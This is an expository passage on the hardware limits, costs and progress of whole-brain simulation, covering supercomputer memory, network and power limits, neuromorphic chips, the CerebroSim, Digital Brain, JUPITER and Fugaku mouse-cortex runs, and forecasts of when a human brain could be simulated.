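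A synapse often connects neurons on different nodes, so the pulse must also cross the network. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured this traffic in a whole-brain simulation on LineShine. The average message was 357 bytes, but network links approach full speed only with packets of several thousand bytes. Sent one by one, such messages would use about 4.4% of a link's capacity. On average, each of the program's nearly 295,000 processes had to send messages to about 19,000 others.

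Software can recover part of the loss by using the brain's delays. A pulse takes time to travel along a nerve fibre, and in this simulation the average message had 76 time steps to spare. The program therefore holds messages back and sends those going in the same direction together, while the processors continue with other work.

Even so, the simulation ran at 24.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, 1.1% of the peak of the nodes it used. A simulation of a mouse cortex with much more detailed neurons ran at an estimated 7.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s on Fugaku, about 1.5% of peak. TOP500 added a test called HPCG because Linpack resembles few real programs. Like the simulations, HPCG depends mainly on memory and communication, and LineShine reaches only 0.8% of its peak speed on it, so the simulations' low percentages don't imply poor programming.

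Recent progress in supercomputers looks very different when measured by HPCG instead of Linpack. LineShine came six years after Fugaku and is five times as fast on Linpack, but only 1.4 times as fast on HPCG (22 × 10^15 FLOP/s against 16 × 10^15). Fugaku has unusually fast memory for its speed, which makes LineShine's gain on HPCG look especially small. TaihuLight had unusually slow memory, and LineShine is about 59 times as fast on HPCG and 24 times as fast on Linpack. A brain simulation might therefore gain far more or far less from a new machine than its Linpack ranking suggests.

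The long-term trend is clearer for individual servers. Gholami and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Memory Wall*, calculated that over twenty years peak arithmetic speed grew about 60,000-fold, the rate at which memory delivers data about 100-fold, and the speed of the links between chips about 30-fold. The doubling times were 15, 35 and 49 months respectively. At these rates, the memory and network limits that Zanichelli and colleagues describe will tighten with each generation. An owner can still buy more servers, each with its own memory and links, but growth then again requires more money and electricity.

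Network delay is harder to reduce by spending more. On LineShine, a signal takes 1.07 microseconds per hop. That is fast enough for an electrophysiological model running in real time, where each of the 10,000 steps per second lasts 100 microseconds. But in a run 100 times faster than real time, which would help with studying learning, each step lasts only one microsecond, less than one hop takes. The simulation can still work if neurons on different nodes exchange pulses every few dozen steps, which the delays between distant parts of the brain would often allow. Neurons close together in the brain have much shorter delays, so the program would have to keep them on the same node.

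### Room for the synapses

A simulation must also fit into memory at all, as IBM's group found when it squeezed each synapse into 16 bytes. For the 10^14 synapses that recent simulations assume for a human brain, the sum is simple:

10^14 synapses × 8 bytes = 0.8 petabytes

10^14 synapses × 16 bytes = 1.6 petabytes

Eight bytes can store a synapse's target neuron, strength and delay. A synapse that learns needs more, for example to store the time of its last pulse. In the table of leading machines, the K computer (2011) was the first with at least 0.8 petabytes of memory, and Summit (2018) was the first with at least 1.6. Between 2011 and 2016, the leading machine's peak speed rose elevenfold while its memory shrank slightly. Forecasts based only on operations leave out this lack of memory growth.

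LineShine has 13 petabytes of memory, about eight times what 10^14 synapses need at 16 bytes each. Only 1.45 petabytes of it is fast memory, which is enough for 8 bytes per synapse but not 16. If the brain has 10^15 synapses, the number in the roadmap, 16 bytes each would need 16 petabytes, more than any machine in the table has.

Bostrom assumed in 1997 that computers would continue to have about one byte of memory for each operation per second. Blue Gene/L had 0.09 bytes, and LineShine has 0.005, about a two-hundredth of what he expected. Since 2005, the leading machine's memory has doubled about every 28 months, while its speed has doubled every 19. Markram and Schürmann estimated that simulating a human brain with detailed neurons would take 10^18 FLOP/s and 100 petabytes of memory. A machine reached that speed in 2022. LineShine has about an eighth of that memory, and at the pace since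 2005 the leading machine would have the full amount in about 2033.

A simulation can avoid the memory shortage by not storing its synapses. The program generates the network's connections from a formula and a string of pseudo-random numbers, then runs the formula again whenever a neuron fires to get the same list of targets. Feng and colleagues use this method on LineShine, where arithmetic is plentiful and memory is scarce. The method only works if the wiring follows a compact rule, so it could not regenerate a measured connectome. Synapses that change with experience also need memory for their new strengths. The method therefore makes human-sized simulations easier, but not the emulation of a particular brain.

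### Twenty watts and 42 megawatts

Until about 2005, a smaller transistor used less power. In 1974 the IBM engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues worked out that if engineers shrank every dimension of a transistor by 30% and reduced its voltage in proportion, the transistor would take up half the area, use half the power and switch about 1.4 times as fast. A chip of the same size could then hold twice as many transistors, all of them faster, without getting hotter.

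Engineers call this Dennard scaling. It ended when voltages could fall no further, because at very low voltages a transistor leaks current even when it is off. Engineers could still fit more transistors onto a chip, but each generation produced more heat per square millimetre, and raising the clock speed added to the heat. The processors in the fifth-fastest computer of November 2005 ran at 3.6 billion ticks per second, while those in LineShine, two decades later, run at 1.55 billion. Designers used the extra transistors to add cores and widen arithmetic units, which explains most of the growth described above.

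A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts. LineShine draws 42.2 megawatts during the Linpack test, 2.1 million times as much, and the ratio equals 21 doublings of efficiency. Efficiency has doubled every 31 months on average since 2005, so a machine with LineShine's speed would run on 20 watts in about 2080. (The list's figures usually leave out cooling. For Tianhe-2 it raised the total from 17.8 to 24 megawatts, according to Data Center Knowledge's *China's Milky Way-2 Is World's Top Supercomputer* (2013), but that adds less than half a doubling.)

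This comparison understates the computer's disadvantage, because it assumes that the machine simulates the brain in real time. A slower simulation draws power for longer. IBM's 2012 run on Sequoia, for example, took 1,542 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity. Sequoia draws 7.9 megawatts, which is 18.6 doublings more than a brain. Over 1,542 seconds, a machine with this power draw consumes about 12 billion joules, or 3,400 kilowatt-hours. A brain uses 20 joules for one second of activity, so the energy gap is 29.2 doublings.

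Simulating neurons in as much detail as Blue Brain did would widen the gap again by roughly the 11 to 14 doublings that separated its model from IBM's, for a total of 40 to 43. Nobody knows whether a faithful simulation needs all that detail. If it doesn't, the correction should be smaller. On the other hand, the brain's 20 watts also power learning, chemical signalling and keeping the cells alive, none of which the Sequoia simulation included.

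A simulated brain doesn't have to use as little power as a real one. Running LineShine at full power for a year takes about 370 million kilowatt-hours, which costs $37 million at 10 cents each, and governments pay bills of that size. Power becomes a limit when a model needs much more computation. At today's efficiency, a machine that could deliver a thousand times as much computation as LineShine would draw 42 gigawatts, the output of about forty large nuclear reactors. If its owners can't supply more than 42 megawatts, they would have to wait for ten doublings of efficiency, until about 2052.

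Choosing a more efficient conventional computer doesn't help much. The most efficient machine on the list of June 2026, KAIROS in Toulouse, does 73 billion operations per second per watt, only 1.4 times as many as LineShine. KAIROS is also a small system, which makes high efficiency easier to achieve.

### Neuromorphic machines

A conventional computer uses much of its energy to move data. Fetching a number from a separate memory chip takes on the order of a hundred times as much energy as multiplying it. Neuromorphic chips keep the data for each group of neurons next to the circuits that process them, and those circuits do most of their work only when a pulse arrives. In principle this suits brain simulation, because most neurons are silent most of the time.

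SpiNNaker, which Steve Furber's group at the University of Manchester completed in 2018, uses a million simple processor cores of a type common in mobile phones. Its special feature is a network that carries packets of 40 or 72 bits, about the size needed to report that a neuron fired. The group designed it to run up to a billion point neurons in real time on about 100 kilowatts.

The most careful test of SpiNNaker used a much smaller network, a patch of cortex with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. Van Albada and colleagues (2018) simulated it on SpiNNaker and, using the program NEST, on an ordinary computer cluster. To match NEST's accuracy, SpiNNaker had to run about 20 times slower than real time, and it used about as much energy per synaptic event as the cluster did at its most energy-efficient setting. Designing a chip to resemble the brain therefore did not automatically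 save energy, although SpiNNaker's chips were made with much older manufacturing technology than the cluster's. Rhodes and colleagues later rewrote the software and got SpiNNaker to run the same network in real time.

The makers of newer machines claim far more neurons per watt. Intel's Hala Point, which went to Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, has 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, holds up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, and draws at most 2,600 watts. In August 2025 Zhejiang University announced Darwin Monkey, which has over 2 billion neurons and over 100 billion synapses and draws about 2,000 watts. Its developers reported running an AI language model on it, as well as preliminary simulations of animal brains, including a macaque's. In Dresden, a successor to SpiNNaker has about five million cores, and its makers say it can hold at least 5 billion neurons.

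All these numbers are capacities, and a simulation of the human brain would reach these machines' synapse limits long before their neuron limits. Hala Point has room for about 110 synapses per neuron and Darwin Monkey for about 50, while a human neuron has over a thousand. Matching the brain's neuron count would take 75 Hala Points drawing 195 kilowatts, but matching its synapse count would take about 780, drawing 2 megawatts. That is a twentieth of LineShine's power, an improvement of 4.4 doublings, and leaves a gap of 16.6 doublings to the brain's power use.

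The chips hold even less when the wiring comes from a real animal. Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, put the fruit fly's connectome of 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses onto Loihi 2. The simulation ran orders of magnitude faster than on conventional hardware, and its advantage grew when fewer neurons were active, as expected from the chip's design. But the connectome filled 12 chips, which are supposed to hold about 12 million neurons, because some fly neurons connect to very many others and each part of the chip can store only a limited number of inputs and outputs.

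At that density, all of Hala Point would hold 96 fly brains, or about 13 million neurons and 5 billion synapses. A machine for 10^14 synapses would need about 21,000 Hala Points and up to 54 megawatts, more than LineShine draws. The estimate is crude, since human wiring differs from a fly's and engineers have only begun fitting real connectomes onto these chips.

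## Human-scale simulations of simple neurons, 2024 to 2026

The brain-sized simulations of the 2020s ran on conventional supercomputers and used point neurons. Three Japanese researchers had predicted them in 2019, after simulating a network with more than a third as many neurons as the human cortex.

### The K computer and its successors

*Large-Scale Simulation of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model* (Igarashi, Yamaura and Yamazaki, 2019) describes a simulated six-layered sheet of cortex with 6.04 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 24.5 trillion synapses. The model's cell types, neuron density and connection probabilities came mostly from the mouse motor cortex. One second of activity took about 350 seconds to simulate on Japan's K computer, with the neurons firing about four times a second on average.

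Most connections within the cortex are short, and the researchers used this to reduce traffic between processors. They cut the sheet into squares 1.3 mm wide and gave one square to each of 63,504 nodes. Each square held 95,000 neurons and 360 million synapses. At 14 bytes each, the synapses took up 5 gigabytes. Nearly half of them joined two neurons in the same square, and the rest led to the eight surrounding squares. Since each node exchanged signals only with its neighbours, the running time hardly changed as the sheet grew from 576 nodes to 63,504.

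A human cortex has 16 billion neurons, nearly three times as many as this model. The group also built a cerebellum model. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) lists a run of it on the K computer with 68 billion neurons, about as many as a human cerebellum has. Each simulated second took 416 seconds to run. Igarashi and colleagues estimated that simulating a human cortex and cerebellum together would take more than four times the computing resources of their cortex run. They expected the exascale machines of the 2020s to be about 100 times as fast as the K computer, and concluded that these machines could run spiking networks the size of a whole human brain. They thought a simulation of a human-sized cortex was possible within five years.

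By these figures, an exascale machine would need about 14 seconds to simulate one second of whole-brain activity. Igarashi and colleagues didn't make that calculation, and they gave a reason to doubt it. Each node of Fugaku, the K computer's successor, would compute 20 times as fast as one of K's nodes but have only twice the network bandwidth. Their model was also a single uniform region without the long fibres that join distant parts of a real brain, and signals on those fibres would have to travel beyond neighbouring nodes.

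### One man's brain scans on 14,012 GPUs

By 2023, a group at Fudan University in Shanghai had simulated 86 billion neurons on a computer with about an eighth of the peak speed of an exascale machine. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes the published version of the model, called the Digital Brain.

The model starts from MRI scans of Jianfeng Feng, the paper's corresponding author. The researchers divided his brain into 23,863 cubes, or voxels, each 3 mm wide. They gave each voxel neurons in proportion to its grey matter, the tissue that contains the cell bodies. Voxels in the cortex received about 834,000 neurons on average. The researchers used diffusion imaging, which tracks the movement of water along bundles of nerve fibres, to estimate how likely neurons in one voxel were to connect to those in another.

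Only 0.72% of the pairs of voxels were connected, so about 4 million measured values describe the long-distance wiring. The model has 47.8 trillion synapses, or about 12 million for each of those values. Software chose the individual connections at random.

The total of 47.8 trillion synapses may be too high. Lu and colleagues gave each neuron an average of 1,000 incoming synapses in the cortex and the regions just beneath it, and 100 in the brainstem and cerebellum. Those averages give a total of 23.9 trillion, half the stated figure. They may have counted each connection twice because it acts through two kinds of receptor. The lower total also fits the hardware better, since the GPUs had 224 terabytes of memory, which is less than 5 bytes for each of 47.8 trillion synapses.

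The simulation ran 65 times slower than real time when the neurons fired at an average of 7 hertz, 79 times slower at 15 hertz and 119 times slower at 30 hertz. At 7 hertz, the GPUs delivered 9 to 18 times as many signals to synapses per second of computing as the K computer had, depending on which synapse total is right. The GPUs had about 15 times the peak speed of the K computer's nodes and updated the neurons every millisecond instead of every tenth of a millisecond. Most of the improvement in four years therefore came from faster hardware and coarser time steps.

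### Fitting the model to the scans

Lu and colleagues also tried to make the network behave like Feng's brain. Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of nearby neurons with a delay. The researchers simulated a network, calculated the blood-oxygen signal its firing would produce in each voxel, and compared this with Feng's scan, with images taken every 0.8 seconds. An algorithm then adjusted the strengths of the synapses to bring the simulated signal closer to the scan.

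The algorithm estimated one distribution of synaptic strengths for all neurons of the same type in the same voxel or cortical layer, because there was too little data to fit trillions of strengths separately. The researchers fitted these distributions on a network of 200 million neurons with 100 synapses each, then drew the strengths for the 86 billion neurons from them.

While Feng was at rest, the simulated and measured signals had an average correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is weak evidence that the model works like his brain, because the algorithm kept adjusting the model to fit the measured signals during the comparison.

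A second experiment was a better test. Feng looked at 30 pictures in the scanner and rated the pleasantness of each from 0 to 10. The researchers converted the signal from his primary visual cortex into electrical input for the same region of the model, and left the other regions as they had been at rest. The correlation was 0.98 in the visual region, where they had fitted the input to the scan, and averaged about 0.5 over the whole brain. It was 0.79 in the cerebellum but only 0.35 in the brainstem. Regions with more connections to the visual cortex tended to match better, so the diffusion scan had probably captured some of the main routes that signals take.

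The researchers then trained a linear formula to predict Feng's ratings from his real brain activity, and applied it to the model's activity. The predicted ratings had a correlation of 0.575 with the real ones, which accounts for about a third of their variation. The model didn't judge the pictures itself, because the formula was fitted to Feng's brain activity and the model's input was his brain's response to each picture, which may already have contained information about whether he liked it.

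In the 2023 version of the test, Lu and colleagues left the input regions out of the formula and got a correlation of 0.655 on 16 pictures. This makes it less likely that the formula simply recovered the rating from the input, but doesn't rule it out, because the same information could have spread from the input regions to the rest of the model. Repeating the test with scrambled long-distance wiring would show how much the measured connections contribute.

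Wang and Aimone considered this the first simulation of its size both to use measured biological constraints and to attempt a cognitive task, but said such experiments represent the brain only roughly. Lu and colleagues acknowledged that the network leaves out learning and signal travel time, and that a cortical neuron may have 10,000 synapses instead of 1,000. They also wrote that matching blood-oxygen signals is a limited way to validate the model.

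### Twenty billion neurons on JUPITER

A group led from the Jülich Research Centre in Germany wants to simulate a network as large as the human cortex, with more synapses per neuron, on JUPITER, Europe's fastest supercomputer. Tangermann reported in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* that the team had shown that a network with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections could run on the machine. The paper behind the report makes a weaker claim, although the report's wording suggests a completed run.

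In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) conclude from tests on Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer, that a human-scale network "can be reached" on JUPITER. Their largest complete simulation used 1,024 of Leonardo's GPUs, with 225,000 neurons on each, for a total of about 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses. JUPITER has around 24,000 chips, according to Helmholtz's *JUPITER is Europe's fastest supercomputer*.

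To study larger networks, the researchers used dry runs. In their method, each GPU builds its own part of the network without exchanging data with the others, so four GPUs can build four parts of a network designed for thousands of GPUs. The researchers can then measure how much memory each part takes and how long it takes to build. The published estimate is good evidence that the network would fit into JUPITER's memory, but it doesn't show how fast the simulation would run, because no neuron fires in a dry run.

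These tests use a standard benchmark network of excitatory and inhibitory neurons, in which any neuron may connect to any other. Golosio and colleagues also ran a model of 32 areas of a macaque's visual cortex, with more realistic wiring and 4.1 million neurons. On 32 GPUs, it ran about 15 times slower than real time. Jülich's most detailed comparable model of the human cortex covers one hemisphere with 3.5 million neurons and over 42 billion synapses, according to EBRAINS's *Spiking neural networks reach a new level*. The network planned for JUPITER has about 5,700 times as many neurons as that model.

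### CerebroSim, step by step

In September 2026, Feng and colleagues reported the LineShine simulation, which has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about 1,200 per neuron. Their program, CerebroSim, ran on 18,432 nodes at 24.44 × 10^15 FLOP/s. They built the network much as the Shanghai group built theirs.

They first used an MRI scan to place the neurons, again in proportion to each voxel's grey matter volume. They assigned 16 billion neurons to 18,432 voxels in the cortex, and 70 billion to only 1,536 voxels in the rest of the brain, or about 46 million per voxel there.

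The researchers derived the connection probabilities from diffusion imaging. For each voxel, they divided the strength of its link to every other voxel by the total strength of all its links. If 60% of a voxel's total link strength went to one region and 40% to another, each of its long-distance synapses had a 60% chance of going to the first region and a 40% chance of going to the second. Diffusion scans show where a bundle of fibres runs but not which way the signals travel, so a model built from them can connect the right pair of regions in the wrong direction.

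Within each voxel, the leaky integrate-and-fire neurons form a standard circuit of excitatory cells, which make their targets more likely to fire, and inhibitory cells, which make their targets less likely to fire. Random background pulses keep the network active. The program draws each synapse's strength and delay from normal distributions, so a neuron's history doesn't affect its connections.

The synapses then stay fixed throughout the run. Feng and colleagues write that biologists don't yet know enough about how synapses change to choose reliable learning rules for a whole brain.

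CerebroSim's slowdown relative to real time is unknown because the researchers don't report how much brain activity the main part of the simulation covered. That part took between 2,867 and 2,930 seconds of computing at each size they tested, so it ran about 2,900 times slower than real time if it covered one second of activity, or about 50 times slower if it covered a minute. We can't calculate the slowdown from the rate of 24.44 × 10^15 FLOP/s, because the number of operations per simulated second depends on how the program handles each synapse.

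In the paper, quadrupling the number of nodes from 4,608 to 18,432 made the whole-brain simulation about 3.8 times faster. For a model half the size, the last doubling of nodes gave a smaller gain because the processors ran out of calculations to do while they waited for messages. Adding nodes will therefore speed up a whole-brain model only to a point, and this limit may prevent it from running in real time.

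Feng and colleagues simulated a normal brain and one with epilepsy, both at rest, and plotted the firing of 5,638 neurons from four voxels of the cortex. In the epileptic version, excitatory neurons fired in irregular clusters and inhibitory neurons followed them less closely. They don't explain which settings produced the epilepsy or compare the firing with recordings from patients. The plots show that the model can produce two different firing patterns, but not that either matches a human brain. The researchers acknowledge that the output of spiking simulations doesn't yet agree with functional MRI.

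### Synapses from a random seed

CerebroSim saves memory by using a pseudo-random number generator to regenerate synapses instead of storing them. The generator turns a starting number, called a seed, into a long sequence that looks random, and the same seed always gives the same sequence.

When a neuron fires, the program calculates a seed from the neuron's number, the group of synapses involved, a number chosen for the whole run and a few other values. The generator turns this seed into a list of target neurons, with a strength and a delay for each. The program then discards the list and recreates it the next time the neuron fires.

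The method works because a randomly wired network contains very little information. The scans and the circuit model determine how many synapses run from one group of neurons to another, but nothing determines which cells they join. The program can therefore use any list of connections the generator produces, as long as it has the right statistics.

A real neuron connects to particular cells, and a random seed can't reproduce those connections. Identifying one neuron out of 86 billion takes 37 bits, so a plain list of targets for 100 trillion synapses takes about 0.46 petabytes, not counting strengths and delays. Regularities in the wiring, such as the large share of short connections, could shorten the list. But the computer would still have to store everything the regularities don't predict, and those details are part of what distinguishes one person's brain from another's.

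Learning causes the same difficulty, because the generator always returns a synapse's original strength. The program could store a correction for every synapse that has changed, but the method would save less memory as the network learned more.

Feng and colleagues measured the memory saving on 144 nodes, with 0.78% of the brain's regions. A more compact index of the synapses reduced memory use to 65% of what a standard format needs, and regenerating the synapses instead of storing them reduced it to 21.8%. They report almost no effect on the running time. The whole-brain model could have run without regeneration. It runs on as few as 4,608 nodes, which have 2.65 petabytes of memory, or about 27 bytes per synapse, and that is enough to store every synapse.

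### The size of a brain

| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K computer, 2019 | 6.04 billion | 24.5 trillion | 4,100 | about 350 |
| Digital Brain, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 560 | 65 to 119 |
| JUPITER, projected in 2025 | 20 billion | 100 trillion | 5,000 | no full run reported |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 1,200 | not published |

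Izhikevich's 2005 run and IBM's 2012 run had already simulated as many neurons as a human brain has, so researchers met that goal well before 2030. The newer models match that scale and are more useful because they take some of their wiring from scans of human brains. The Digital Brain is also much faster than either earlier run.

The formula in the first section predicted this fairly well. For neurons that take a thousandth of the computation of those in Blue Brain's column, it gave 2020, 2026 or 2033, depending on the doubling time. The Digital Brain arrived between the first two dates and ran slower than real time by a factor close to the column's 10 to 100. To run in real time at 7 hertz, its speed would have to double six more times. Counting from 2023, that would take until 2029 if speed doubles every year, and until 2036 if it doubles every 26 months, as it has for recent supercomputers.

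None of these networks reproduces an individual's wiring. If Lu and colleagues rebuilt the Digital Brain from the same scans with a different seed, the two versions would have the same statistics but share hardly any synapses, and neither would be a better model of Feng. The networks also can't learn while they run, and they have no body or senses to produce behaviour with. By the definitions in the first section, they are brain simulations but not whole-brain emulations.

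Thomas Nowotny, a mathematical physicist at the University of Sussex who helped develop synapse regeneration for GPUs, makes the same distinction. According to Tangermann, Nowotny told New Scientist that even if researchers can make simulations the size of a brain, "we can't make simulations of the brain".

Size may still matter for science. Markus Diesmann, who leads the Jülich project, said in the same article that large networks can do "qualitatively different things than small ones". There is good reason to expect this, because each neuron in a network much smaller than the brain must either receive fewer inputs or share more of them with its neighbours, and both change how the neurons fire together. A full-sized network avoids both problems if it also has realistic numbers of synapses, which the Digital Brain lacks.

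The results from Shanghai suggest the opposite, at least for blood-oxygen signals. Lu and colleagues used 200 million neurons for the fitting and found that networks of any larger size could reproduce the signals about as consistently. Functional MRI averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons in each voxel of cortex, so it probably can't show what the other 85.8 billion neurons contribute. Recordings from many single neurons at once would be a better test, but Feng and colleagues note that no method yet captures spikes, wiring and whole-brain activity together.

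### The case for studying disease

The researchers who build these models mostly want to use them to study disease. Feng and colleagues hope to investigate epilepsy and neurodegeneration by changing one part of a simulated brain at a time and observing the effect, which doctors can't do with patients. Later, they hope to screen drugs. A model that simulates individual neurons is well suited to this in principle, because many drugs act on particular receptors. The Digital Brain has four types of receptor, so a researcher could weaken one type throughout the simulated brain and see how activity changes.

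If a disease changes the balance between excitation and inhibition in similar ways in many patients, a model with the right averages might be enough to study it, without a copy of anyone's brain. But a model that has only been matched to blood-oxygen signals at rest could have the wrong averages and predict the wrong response to a drug.

Full-sized models also compete with The Virtual Brain, software developed with support from the Human Brain Project. It represents whole populations of neurons with a few equations and needs far less computing power. Lu and colleagues note that it is already in a large clinical trial. To justify the extra computing, a simulation of 86 billion neurons would have to predict something about patients that The Virtual Brain gets wrong.

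Epilepsy is a sensible disease to start with because, as Wang and Aimone point out, its abnormal activity shows up over short periods. Many other neurological conditions develop over weeks or months. At the Digital Brain's best speed, simulating eight weeks of a patient's life would take ten years.

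## The detailed mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025

The human-scale networks of the 2020s all used point neurons. One of the largest simulations with biophysical neurons covers only a mouse's cortex. Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and ten colleagues presented it in November 2025 at SC25, a supercomputing conference in St. Louis. Tadashi Yamazaki of the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo and Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute in Seattle led the two main teams, according to the university's *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025).

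The model has about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions. Feng and colleagues report that it ran on 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes at an estimated 7.31 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Arkhipov told GeekWire that each neuron consisted of hundreds of compartments, and that one second of activity took no more than 32 seconds to simulate. He added that simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller. For example, *Enhanced beta power emerges from simulated parkinsonian primary motor cortex* describes a model of 10,073 neurons, some with over 700 compartments, that took about two hours to simulate one second.

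The Fugaku run is a fair test of the forecast in the first section because it closely resembles the column that the forecast starts from. Blue Brain's column also had hundreds of compartments per neuron and ran 10 to 100 times slower than real time, so k is close to 1. The neuron count grew from 10,000 in November 2007 to 9 million in November 2025, which is 9.8 doublings, or one every 22 months. Blue Brain's models grew at the same average pace until 2023.

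The Allen Institute's models have grown faster. *Building and simulating a biophysically detailed network model* (Billeh, Gratiy and colleagues, 2018) described a model of the mouse's primary visual cortex with about 51,000 detailed neurons among 230,000 cells. The number of detailed neurons then grew to 9 million in a little over seven years, which is 7.5 doublings, or about one a year. But the team now uses 92% of one of the world's largest computers, so it can't keep up that pace by using more of the machine.

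### Measurements and guesses

The Allen Institute supplied data from two of its public collections. The Cell Types Database contains the shapes of individual neurons and recordings of their electrical responses, and the Connectivity Atlas maps the routes of nerve fibres between regions of the mouse brain.

To model a recorded cell, researchers start from its measured shape and adjust the density of each type of ion channel until the model responds to a current as the real cell did. The Allen Institute's *Perisomatic Single Neurons* describes fitting the model to current steps of a single strength, then testing it with all the other stimuli applied to the real cell. Passing these tests is good evidence that a model neuron fires realistically on its own. In a network, however, most inputs arrive on the branches, and the fitting procedure places the ion channels only at the cell body.

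The model has 15 types of ion channel, according to the University of Electro-Communications' Japanese release, *世界で最も精緻な仮想脳シミュレーションの一つが脳研究のあり方を変えようとする* (2025). Because the channels are around the cell body, the dendrites carry current but can't produce local pulses. Critics gave those pulses as their main reason for thinking that Kurzweil's lower estimate of the brain's computing power was too small. The model therefore spends computing power on the shape of the dendrites but leaves out much of what they may compute.

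Neulite's *Specifications and Limitations* lists other simplifications in the program that ran the model. Neulite replaces each neuron's axon, the fibre that carries its output, with a simplified artificial one. Rules specify which populations of neurons connect, and software then places each synapse at random on the receiving cell. Every synapse follows the same kind of equation, in which the effect of a pulse rises and then fades. The only outside input is a constant current, so researchers can't yet feed the network recorded pulses from an eye or a whisker. The smaller 2018 model did receive trains of pulses.

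The measurements of long-distance wiring are also sparse compared with the number of synapses. Eighty-six regions form at most 7,396 ordered pairs, counting each region's connections to itself, so there are about 3.5 million synapses for each pair. An atlas of fibre routes can't show which individual cells those synapses join.

Arkhipov told GeekWire that getting a model to run doesn't make it complete or accurate, and that biological realism would require much more experimental data and model building. The model has no plasticity, so its connections don't change with experience. It also lacks neuromodulators and a detailed representation of the senses.

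These gaps limit the medical uses that the Allen Institute hopes for. In the institute's announcement, Dueweke (2025) writes that scientists can use the model to study how damage spreads in Alzheimer's disease or how seizures spread in epilepsy. Seizures are the more realistic subject, since two minutes of activity would take about an hour to simulate. Alzheimer's develops over years, and each year would take 32 years to simulate.

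### What detail costs

CerebroSim simulated about 9,600 times as many neurons as the Fugaku run, or 13 doublings. That ratio is only a rough measure of how much more computing biophysical detail requires, because the two simulations used different computers and ran at different speeds. CerebroSim's nodes had about 4.5 times the peak speed of Fugaku's, and its slowdown relative to real time is unknown. Each detailed neuron on Fugaku took about 1,400 times as much computing capacity as one of CerebroSim's point neurons if CerebroSim ran 50 times slower than real time, but only 23 times as much if it ran 2,900 times slower.

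Runs with published slowdowns allow a better comparison. The capacity that each neuron takes up is:

capacity per neuron = peak speed × slowdown / number of neurons

For the mouse cortex, this gives about 1.75 × 10^12 operations per neuron per simulated second. The last column of the table gives the ratio of that figure to the same quantity for each of three point-neuron runs. The slowdown for IBM's rat-scale run, at its actual firing rate of 7.2 hertz, comes from Lu and colleagues.

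| Point-neuron run | Neurons | Synapses per neuron | Peak speed used (10^15 FLOP/s) | Slowdown | Cost of a detailed neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, rat scale, 2007 | 58 million | 8,000 | 0.09 | 65 | 17,000 times |
| K computer, 2019 | 6.04 billion | 4,100 | 8 | 350 | 3,700 times |
| Digital Brain, 2024 | 86 billion | 560 | 120 | 65 | 19,000 times |

The K computer run is the closest match. It had about as many synapses per neuron as the mouse cortex's 2,900, while the Digital Brain had far fewer and used coarser time steps. Comparison with the K run suggests that biophysical detail requires about 12 doublings, and comparison with the other two runs gives 14. These figures are rough because programs reach different fractions of a computer's peak speed, but the earlier comparison of Blue Brain's column with IBM's rat-scale model gave almost the same range, 11 to 14 doublings. Nearly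 twenty years of progress in hardware and software doesn't seem to have much reduced the extra computation that detail requires relative to simple neurons.

The run also tests the Oxford roadmap's estimate for electrophysiological models. If the estimated speed and the slowdown of 32 are from the same run, the computer did 2.3 × 10^17 operations per simulated second, or 2.6 × 10^10 per neuron. That is between the roadmap's original figure of 10^11 per neuron and the corrected figure of 10^10. But the roadmap assumed 10,000 compartments per neuron, and the Fugaku model had only hundreds. The run therefore used at least ten times as much computation per compartment as the corrected figure implies, although some of it went into synapses. Simulating a human brain in real time with 10,000 compartments per neuron could need considerably more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

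### The extrapolation from 2025

The doubling formula can now start from 9 million neurons in November 2025 instead of 10,000 in 2006. Igarashi and colleagues put the human cortex at 16 billion neurons, which is 1,800 times as many as the model has, or 10.8 doublings. Including the rest of the brain adds 2.4 doublings, and running the simulation in real time instead of 32 times slower adds five.

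| Target | Doublings | T = 12 months | T = 18 months | T = 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse brain | 3.0 | 2028 | 2030 | 2031 |
| Human cortex | 10.8 | 2036 | 2042 | 2047 |
| Human cortex, real time | 15.8 | 2041 | 2049 | 2057 |
| Human brain | 13.2 | 2039 | 2045 | 2052 |
| Human brain, real time | 18.2 | 2044 | 2053 | 2062 |

In the first section's table, the dates for a human brain were 2030, 2041 and 2053. After 19 years, the date is nine years later assuming yearly doubling, and one year earlier assuming doubling every two years. The evidence since 2006 therefore favours the slowest version of the forecast. Using GeekWire's figure of 21 billion neurons for the human cortex adds only 0.4 of a doubling.

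The leading supercomputers have doubled in speed every 26 months since 2013. At that rate, a simulation of the human cortex would be possible in 2049. This date is slightly too pessimistic, because Fugaku dates from 2020 and faster machines already exist. LineShine has five times Fugaku's peak speed. If the simulation ran five times as fast on it, only 8.4 doublings would remain, and the date would be about 2044. But LineShine is only 1.4 times as fast as Fugaku on HPCG, a test whose workload is more like a brain simulation, and a speedup that small would remove most of the five-year gain.

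All these dates assume that researchers want a larger model to run at least as fast as the mouse cortex did. If they accept a slower simulation, they can run a much larger one now. Arkhipov told GeekWire that a macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku. Each Fugaku node has 48 computing cores and 32 gigabytes of memory, and in the mouse run it simulated only about 62 neurons. A macaque brain would put about 38,000 neurons on each node, with 850 kilobytes of memory per neuron. But if the running time grew in proportion, one second of the macaque's brain activity would take more than five hours to simulate.

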